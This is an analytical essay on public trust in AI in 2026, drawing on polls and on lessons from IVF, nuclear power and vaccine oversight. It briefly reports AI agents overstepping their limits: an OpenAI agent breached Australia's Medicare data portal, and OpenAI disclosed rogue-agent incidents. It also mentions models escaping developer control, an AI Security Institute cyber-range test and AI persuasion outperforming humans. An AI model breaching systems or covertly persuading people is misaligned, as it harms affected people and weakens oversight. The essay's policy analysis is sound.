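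Americans accepted IVF anyway, so the public can accept a treatment it wants without a strong regulator. This is evidence against the strongest version of Woods's argument, but it doesn't show that IVF needed no oversight, because public approval is little evidence of how carefully clinics work. Barber had told the board that scientists usually resist outside rules, yet compulsory ethics review since 1966 had raised standards without noticeably slowing research. Some British researchers now see regulation as an advantage. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in July 2026 said that licensing and HFEA oversight helped make Britain one of the few places able to do rigorous embryo research.

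The British process also seems to have produced a more stable settlement. In the Ipsos survey, 45 percent of people in the UK supported research on embryos and about 21 percent opposed it. Across the four countries surveyed, an average of 51 percent of those who did not oppose the research thought the 14-day limit was about right, though 27 percent did not know. In the United States, Alabama's supreme court ruled in February 2024 that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Some clinics stopped treatment, and the legislature soon passed a law to shield clinics and patients. Baptist News Global reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, adopted a resolution on IVF that year, and that a Senate bill to guarantee access failed. In July 2026 Jezebel's *Threats to IVF Are Ramping Up, New Report Says* described new pressure on the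 treatment.

Britain's inquiry explains only part of the difference. Americans are also more religious, and their dispute over abortion extends to anything that involves embryos. Most of them don't want the courts to settle the matter either. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of adults wanted to outlaw destroying IVF embryos, about a third opposed such a law, and 4 in 10 had no view either way.

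### Acceptance without trust in the industry

None of these polls asked whether people trust fertility clinics, and people can approve of IVF while suspecting that clinics overcharge or oversell. Their approval also doesn't extend to everything the industry might do next. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *New Poll from EPPC Reveals Widespread Concern about Genetic Screening of Embryos* (2025) reports a 2025 YouGov poll in which four in five American voters had at least some concerns about screening embryos. The centre is a conservative think tank that campaigns on the subject, so its questions may have encouraged worry.

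People may also accept a treatment without wanting to pay for it. In Britain, 57 percent thought in 2026 that the National Health Service should fund fertility treatment, while 67 percent supported access through the service in a 2022 survey reported by the Progress Educational Trust. The questions may have been worded differently, and the health service was short of money. Support for embryo research rose by 4 points over the same period, so a moral turn against IVF probably doesn't explain the difference.

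Patients have direct experience of the clinics. Around one child in every British classroom was conceived through IVF, according to the HFEA's *Choose a Fertility Clinic* (2025). In the HFEA's *National Patient Survey 2024* (2025), 73 percent of patients were satisfied with their latest treatment, compared with 59 percent of Black patients and 50 percent of Asian patients. Only 62 percent of private patients had received a personalised breakdown of costs, and 40 percent of those paid more than the amount quoted. The HFEA can withdraw a clinic's licence, but Parliament has given it no power over prices.

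## Public trust in AI in 2026

In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Most also doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly or that the government can regulate it. IVF was received more warmly, with most Americans approving of it within days of the first IVF birth. Despite their concerns about AI, about half of adults now use chatbots such as ChatGPT.

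### One jump, then a plateau

The Pew Research Center has asked people about their concern and excitement about AI since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | All adults | 18-29 | 30-49 | 50-64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
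| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came in less than eight months, between a survey that ended on 18 December 2022 and one that began on 31 July 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Both surveys used the same wording, though the 2021 question had described AI differently, as computer programs that learn to do human tasks. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the 2022 survey. By the following summer, millions of people had tried it, and well-known figures in technology had publicly warned that AI could escape human control.

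Gallup's results have changed more than Pew's. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, the share saying that AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The sharp rise after 2025 returned opinion to about where it was in 2023. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, which may be why only Gallup's results show the dip.

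Gallup also lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports no such category. It found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected the reverse. Two weeks later, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Many people in these majorities probably have mixed feelings.

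### Why young adults turned against AI

In 2021, adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI. By 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited, a larger share than among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found that the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

The first jump was a clear period effect, because concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group at once. The changes that followed are harder to classify. An age effect would leave roughly the same gap between young and old in every survey, but the gap between the youngest group and those aged 50 to 64 reversed in three years, from 17 points to 8 points in the other direction.

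The share of people aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent between 2023 and 2026, and a cohort effect can hardly explain the rise. About a quarter of the group turned 30 in that time, and new adults took their place. If everyone else had kept their opinion, 94 percent of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited, so many young adults must have changed their minds. The same calculation for people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell by 12 points, shows that many of them became less concerned.

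So this was a second period effect, and it differed by age. It could still become a cohort effect if the impressionable-years hypothesis is right and this generation carries its dislike of AI into middle age. But this generation's views moved the furthest in three years, and they could move back. Nobody will know until pollsters question the same generation in its thirties.

Some polls suggest a less hostile mood. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 felt as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. That figure includes anyone who was uncomfortable then and is just as uncomfortable now, so it is compatible with Pew's results. In May, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to think AI would bring economic gains that benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

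### More use without more approval

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, and that 24 percent use one every day. Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but the share using ChatGPT has risen in every survey since 2023.

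Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots help their productivity, while 5 percent of all adults said they hurt it. People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on the country. In the ABC News poll, Americans split 50 to 49 on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

People who use AI more think better of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey from June and July in which 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other traits, but they could not adjust for the most likely explanation, that people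 who dislike AI avoid it.

Even if using AI does improve people's opinion of it, the national effect would be small. Moving 16 percent of adults from the first group into one of the others would lower the national share expecting harm by 2 to 4 points. If most of the remaining non-users took up a chatbot, the industry would gain perhaps ten points.

Americans also rate AI's abilities somewhat more highly than they did. Between 2023 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that AI does worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. The share who saw more harm than good barely changed, going from 40 to 39 percent, so doubts about how well AI works are only part of the reason for distrust.

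### Confidence in companies and the government

Gottfried and his colleagues asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the share who had little or no confidence in each.

| Little or no confidence in | Everyone, 2024 | Everyone, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
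|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Gallup got a similar result when it asked about businesses in general, most of which buy AI rather than build it. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent the year before but above the 2023 level. Among Americans under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

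People trust the leaders of AI companies even less. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in them, and only 3 percent had a lot. When CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use their products, large majorities included gaining power and replacing human workers among the reasons. These answers fit Amodei's description of a public that suspects companies of scheming against it. People doubt the companies' motives, and better products did little to remove such doubts about social media.

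In a late September AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Americans still want AI regulated. The Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent, including most Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

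### Whether distrust of government explains it

People outside the United States are more hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an international survey in which 59 percent said that the benefits of AI products and services outweigh the drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024. In the closest American survey question, from Quinnipiac, 34 percent said that AI would do more good than harm. The two questions differ, but the 25-point gap is too large to come from wording alone.

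Woods's explanation is that Americans trust their government less. Her comparison of a few countries cannot show that this is the cause, but the change of president in January 2025 offers a rough test within one country. When Trump replaced Biden, Republicans became the party with more trust in the federal government. If trust in government shapes opinion of AI, Democrats should then have become more negative about AI and Republicans more positive.

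Part of this happened. As the table shows, confidence in AI regulation moved in opposite directions among supporters of the two parties, and so did confidence in the companies, by 6 or 7 points each way. The companies' owners had not changed, so some Americans apparently judge AI companies by how they feel about the government in office. This supports Woods, but it also suggests that the feeling is partly party loyalty, so a better regulator would not necessarily improve it.

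But these shifts cancelled out, and the share of all adults without confidence in the companies was 59 percent in both years. Pew's measure of general concern also stayed at about half. In Gallup's survey, Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026, while their party held the presidency. Trust in government seems to affect which Americans distrust AI more than it affects how many do. It could still explain differences between countries, where trust in government has been high or low for much longer.

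### Data centres and nuclear plants

In March 2026 Gallup asked about AI data centres for the first time, with nearly the same wording it uses for nuclear plants. Jones reports that 71 percent opposed building one in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was below 71 percent even at its peak in 2001.

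Only a minority of Americans who oppose data centres gave AI itself as a reason when Gallup asked. Half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. The poll therefore doesn't show that Americans fear AI more than radiation. People may fear living near a nuclear plant but still value the electricity it supplies, while a data centre uses a great deal of electricity.

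The Annenberg surveys support the same conclusion. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose the centres as people who never used AI, at 60 and 64 percent.

Annenberg's spring figure is far lower than Gallup's from the same month because Annenberg let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed data centres. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, close to Gallup's result, and by summer that share had risen to 81 percent. But the ABC News poll in October found 72 percent of all adults opposed to a data centre in their community, almost exactly Gallup's March figure, so the rise may have been smaller than it appeared, or partly temporary.

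Jones found no meaningful difference in opposition between age groups in March, but in October 80 percent of under-30s were opposed, compared with 69 percent of people over 65. Young adults are, however, the group most willing to live near a reactor.

Much of the anger is about who makes the decisions. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) quotes Nancy Antunes, a retired woman in Massachusetts, who said that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community". Residents of Niigata, who live beside a reactor that powers Tokyo, could make a similar complaint. The article also reports that 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

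### Fear for jobs

In the Pew survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among under-30s, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent over the same two years, while their general concern about AI rose from 39 to 55 percent. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a larger rise in that age group, from 62 to 75 percent in a single year.

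Fear of job losses is therefore a plausible explanation for why young people turned against AI. It explains the views of people aged 50 to 64 less well. The share of them expecting job losses rose from 69 to 72 percent, while their general concern about AI fell from 56 to 47 percent. Perhaps many of them expect to retire before the losses reach them, whereas a 22-year-old cannot count on that. In a poll of young people covered by TechSpot, 45 percent thought AI would harm their careers and 10 percent thought it would help.

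Some of this fear rests on weak evidence. Talev reports that 27 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, but only 3 percent said they had lost one themselves. Talev also notes that research suggests AI has taken fewer jobs than the poll answers imply. In the same poll, 78 percent said it would be difficult to find a job. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm Generation Lab ran the survey, thinks AI is easy to blame. If he is right, a stronger job market might improve AI's reputation more than any invention would, as high energy prices did for nuclear power.

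### The industry's own warnings

Polls can partly test the investor's claim that Amodei turned the public against AI. Seventy-three percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so the warnings have reached people. But extinction does not seem to be what worries them most. When ABC News asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 percent for the hacking of secure computer systems and 65 percent for the loss of many jobs.

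Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* also reports that the share of voters who described AI as frightening or dangerous when asked how they feel about it has fallen from 16 percent in 2023 to 10 percent. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of warnings have steadily made people more alarmed about AI.

The warnings could have contributed to the jump in concern in the first half of 2023, when they began. But that was also when most people first encountered a chatbot, and Pew did not ask people which of the two had affected them. Executives have predicted large job losses as well as catastrophes. A graduate who cannot find work may be reacting to the job forecasts, the job market or both.

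### Agents that misbehave

AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

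The Medicare breach did little direct damage, but the delay resembles Facebook's silence over Cambridge Analytica and Metropolitan Edison's false assurances about Three Mile Island. In both cases, the public was at least as angry about the silence or false assurances as about the damage.

Such incidents have hardly changed American opinion so far. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a round of warnings about rogue agents, but the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was little changed from March. In Pew's February survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and in AP-NORC's September poll, 64 percent said it was developing too quickly. YouGov did report rising concern that month, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

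These polls were of Americans, and Australians whose health records were at stake might well answer differently. Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts a larger effect from bad news, but people who already expect the worst of a company have little trust left to lose.

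### Distrust inherited from social media

Several of the companies that built social media now build AI, and Americans may have carried over their opinion of them. There is a hint of this in the Annenberg survey, which asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected harm and 6 percent expected good. Children's safety online came second and employment third. The top two worries have little to do with what is new about chatbots, and were already familiar from social media through the Cambridge Analytica scandal over privacy and the 2026 verdicts against Meta over children's safety.

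Fox News found that voters now see big technology companies as a greater threat to the country than the government, which also fits this account. The account is still a guess, though, because these surveys did not follow the same people over time. The best test would be whether people who lost trust in Facebook in 2018 were more suspicious of AI companies in 2023 than otherwise similar people who had not.

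### A benefit already measured

AI has begun to produce the kind of result that Amodei is counting on. In January 2026 The Lancet published a randomised trial by Gommers and colleagues of about 106,000 Swedish women attending breast screening. Radiologists working with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read the scans without it, with no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance.

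This is a benefit that AI has already delivered, and it concerns cancer. None of the polls described here measured whether Americans had heard of it, and there is no sign that it improved their opinion of AI. Gallup's measure of harm rose by 8 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, and Pew's measure of concern rose by 2. A single foreign trial would be unlikely to change either figure, even among people who had read about it.

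The successes of AI-assisted screening, like those of vaccines, are hard to see. A woman whose tumour the new method caught early cannot know that two radiologists would have missed it. Amodei's example of a cure suits his case better, but most of AI's near-term benefits to medicine will probably be more like those in the screening trial.

The public may also be less cynical about AI's medical promises than Amodei thinks. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and 16 percent expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. People are less sure about the care they would receive themselves. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier survey in the same series, found Americans divided on how AI would affect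 health care.

Respondents to the same Annenberg survey expected medical progress from AI, but 39 percent expected its overall effect on the country to be negative and 18 percent expected it to be positive. Amodei could answer that people give little credit for a cure until it exists, as the history of IVF suggests. But a cancer cure would confirm what most Americans already expect of AI, and it would not address what they fear most, which is what the companies will do with their data, their children and their jobs.

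## What the cases imply for the oversight of AI

People often came to distrust earlier technologies because of how those in charge behaved, and governments responded by changing institutions. They separated the bodies that regulated a technology from those that promoted it, sent in inspectors, held inquiries, required labels, consulted local people and compensated the injured. By late 2026 companies, politicians or campaigners had proposed versions of most of these measures for AI, but the US Congress was slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

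### Separating promotion from regulation

The United States, Japan and Britain each once had a single body that both promoted an industry and was responsible for its safety. All three split the two jobs after confidence in the arrangement collapsed. The American and British government offices that test AI models are in a similar position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell AI abroad. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the department that tries to attract AI investment to Britain.

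This does little harm while neither office can stop a release. It would matter more under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. The bill would let only the Commerce Department try to block a dangerous model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

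An AI regulator would also need independence from politicians. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The CDC's loss of public trust after Kennedy became health secretary supports the case for independence.

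Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion did not quickly win public support for it in the United States or Japan, and a similar split probably would not do so for AI. The better argument for a split is that officials with nothing to promote have less reason to hide problems.

### Inspecting the industry

Amodei's preferred model for AI oversight is FINRA, which brokerage firms fund but which gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Companies would submit their most powerful models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first, but companies would later have to take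 part to release a model in the United States.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to design a government version that would report to the SEC. The White House's plans stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

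| Scheme | Who tests the models | Who supervises the testers | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | An industry-funded standards body | The federal government | Review becomes a condition of US release |
| The companies' Standards Authority | Undecided | No government body | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The Commerce Department registers them but sets no standards | The department can ask a federal court to block a model |
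| UK AI Security Institute, already at work | Government researchers | Ministers | None |

Federal inspectors work alongside INPO, the nuclear industry's self-policing body, but the AI companies' Standards Authority would have no regulator behind it with the power to close anything. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of banking that self-regulation can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, agreed that AI needs rules but accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" to write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his complaint is about who writes the rules, and good test results would not answer it.

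It also matters who pays the inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the others to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

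Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result of an evaluation, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but the Gujarat case suggests that developers should also lose the power to choose who audits them.

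To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. One argument for involving a judge is that a government that can halt any model on its own authority can also punish a company it dislikes. Ma reports that Amodei sees courts as a way to spread power out. But the judge would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use.

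The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI, including one in Illinois that requires outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Anthropic has since said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that circulated in November 2026, goes further than any scheme in the table. It would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they do nuclear facilities, and would place independent examiners inside the companies.

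The UK AI Security Institute can only advise, but its work shows what testing by a public body can already do. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that the models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra access because of the institute's own set-up error. A company would have had less reason to publish that error.

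### Investigating accidents

After Fukushima, Japan's parliament appointed a commission that blamed the regulator as well as the company. American aviation has a permanent body that investigates crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board. It neither writes nor enforces the safety rules, so it is free to criticise the agency that does. The law keeps its reports out of damages suits, which makes it easier for the people involved to cooperate.

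Nobody does this job for AI. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026), which is much more than Facebook and TEPCO volunteered about their own failures. But OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach months late.

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* calls for a central government system for reporting AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Reports to a government would not reassure the public unless the government published them or outsiders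 could investigate.

An honest inquiry may lower acceptance at first, as it did after Three Mile Island, so companies have reason to fear one. But hiding a problem can be worse, as it was for Facebook in the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### Labels, seals and the right to refuse

Vermont's labels did not frighten people away from GM food, but labels on AI content have had mixed effects. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People were less likely to believe a headline labelled as AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labelling a headline false reduced belief about three times as much.

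Researchers at Stanford University gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, telling some that AI had written them and others that a human expert had. The arguments shifted opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved.

Labels showing that a system has passed an inspection seem to work better. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and his colleagues asked 302 people about a label certifying that an AI system had passed an outside audit. Respondents reported more trust in the system and more willingness to use it when it had the label, for both trivial and serious purposes. All three studies measured immediate reactions, and none measured whether people thought better of AI companies or regulators.

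Surveys on regulation have a different weakness. A 2023 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurances such as independent checks were in place, and the strongest predictor of trust was a belief that laws and institutions make AI safe. That belief may cause trust, as Woods would expect, or people who like AI may assume that someone is overseeing it.

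A label is most useful to people who can act on it. EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them, such as rejecting a loan. But a job applicant has little choice if every employer uses similar software, and nobody can opt out of a cyberattack that a stranger carries out with AI.

A ban would let a whole country refuse a technology together. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that far surpasses people, outlaw systems with warning traits listed in the bill, and pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the act would cover existing systems. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The EU's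 freeze on new GM products improved the rules without changing many minds, and a pause on AI might do the same.

### Local consent and compensation

Gradient Flow, a newsletter about AI, describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not keep fighting a much richer opponent. Elsewhere, confidentiality agreements stopped officials from telling residents who was building a data centre or how much electricity it would need.

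In Finland, the host municipality can veto a nuclear facility. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted to accept the country's permanent store for spent fuel. Eurajoki was an unusually willing host because it already had reactors and the jobs that came with them. But it could have refused, and that is the kind of local control that Slovic's respondents valued most. One drawback of vetoes is that developers refused in one place may build where residents have less say.

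People may think better of a decision if they had a part in it. *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people approved more of policies made with AI's help when officials had also consulted citizens. Detailed explanations of how the AI worked sometimes backfired by confusing people.

Payments alone can make matters worse. Microsoft was due to pay about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of around 28,000 people. That much money could transform the village's schools and services, but Gradient Flow warns that a larger offer can look like an attempt to buy consent.

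Both nuclear power and vaccines have schemes to compensate people for harm. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, up to a cap. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid the living expenses of families who had left. Vaccine makers pay a small tax on each dose into a fund for people injured by vaccines. Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was at fault, and in return the law shields makers from most lawsuits.

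AI companies disagree about liability. Munis (2026) reports that in Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic backed a competing one. The nuclear and vaccine laws protected companies but also made sure there was money for victims. A limit on AI developers' liability with no fund for victims would copy only the protection for companies.

### Where the analogies fail

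Many people who worry about AI use chatbots anyway, whereas people who doubt nuclear power can't test a reactor themselves. Users can catch a chatbot's mistakes, which gives them some evidence of its competence. But they learn very little about what the company does with their data, or whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Direct use is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, as it was with Facebook.

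AI also changes too fast to accumulate a long safety record. Nuclear plants took decades to accumulate one, and a childhood vaccine stays much the same for years. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December OpenAI's models were beating the institute's hardest network, and the stronger one had a median cost of $168 a run. People would have learned little from a spring certificate about the models on sale that winter. Hashim's most serious objection to Anthropic's draft may be that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so each change would need another act of Congress.

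The people who ran nuclear power and the British beef industry promised that their products were safe, while AI executives warn that theirs may be catastrophic. Amodei argues that being honest about risks people already sense damages trust no more than ignoring them, and may damage it less. The history of mad cow disease supports him. But those earlier officials were consistent, and a company that calls its product dangerous while racing to build it gives people reason to ask why it does not stop. Gradient Flow adds that if executives soften their warnings before selling shares to the public, people will wonder whether they changed their minds or only their public statements.

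Experts who warn about a technology can also have hidden interests. In *Strange Stability*, Matias discusses Benjamin Wilson's new history of the nuclear age. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin publicly opposed a weapons system and became models of the independent expert, although both had contracts with weapons makers. Matias wants governments, universities and auditing firms to offer stable jobs to people who test AI, so that these testers do not depend on the AI industry.

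AI may harm people who never use it, through a hacked hospital, a lost job or a higher electricity bill. In this respect it is closer to nuclear power than to IVF, since other people's use of IVF doesn't affect someone who refuses it. Nuclear power needed rules that applied to everyone.

Unlike the technologies in the earlier cases, AI can argue for its own acceptance. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) reported that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company could use such a system to win acceptance without becoming any more trustworthy. Opinion polls suggest that nobody has yet won acceptance for AI this way. If someone did, rising trust would be weak evidence that AI companies deserved it, and the Stanford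 experiment suggests that labeling the messages would not be enough protection.

### Whether low trust is a problem

Woods warns that low trust can keep people from a useful technology, and distrust can lead to deaths, as in Japan's HPV vaccine scare. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the reactors and polluted the air. If AI can speed up medical research, public resistance to it could also lead to deaths by delaying new treatments.

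Just Security warns that a single disaster could turn the public against AI, and cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure probably overstates the effect of distrust. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

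The opposing view is that distrust makes institutions improve. Americans who distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission helped end its double role, and anger over mad cow disease led Britain to create its Food Standards Agency. Misplaced trust has also done harm, as it did with Facebook before 2018. Maggetti recommends "watchful trust", in which people rely on an institution while somebody keeps checking it. He also cites a proposal to build distrust into the oversight of AI, much as constitutions are written on the assumption that rulers will abuse their power.

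*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could work. Zainab Alalawi and colleagues simulated users, AI developers and regulators who copy whichever strategies are most successful. Effective regulation and safe products could emerge if regulating was not too expensive and users trusted AI only when its regulators did their job. Users who trust AI however well it is regulated give regulators no incentive to regulate it well. In practice, though, users can rarely tell how well a regulator is doing.

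Distrust does not reliably lead to good regulation, however. Philippe Aghion and three other economists found in 2010 that people in less trusting countries want more government regulation, even where they consider the government corrupt. Similarly, most Americans in 2026 want AI regulated but doubt that their government can do it.

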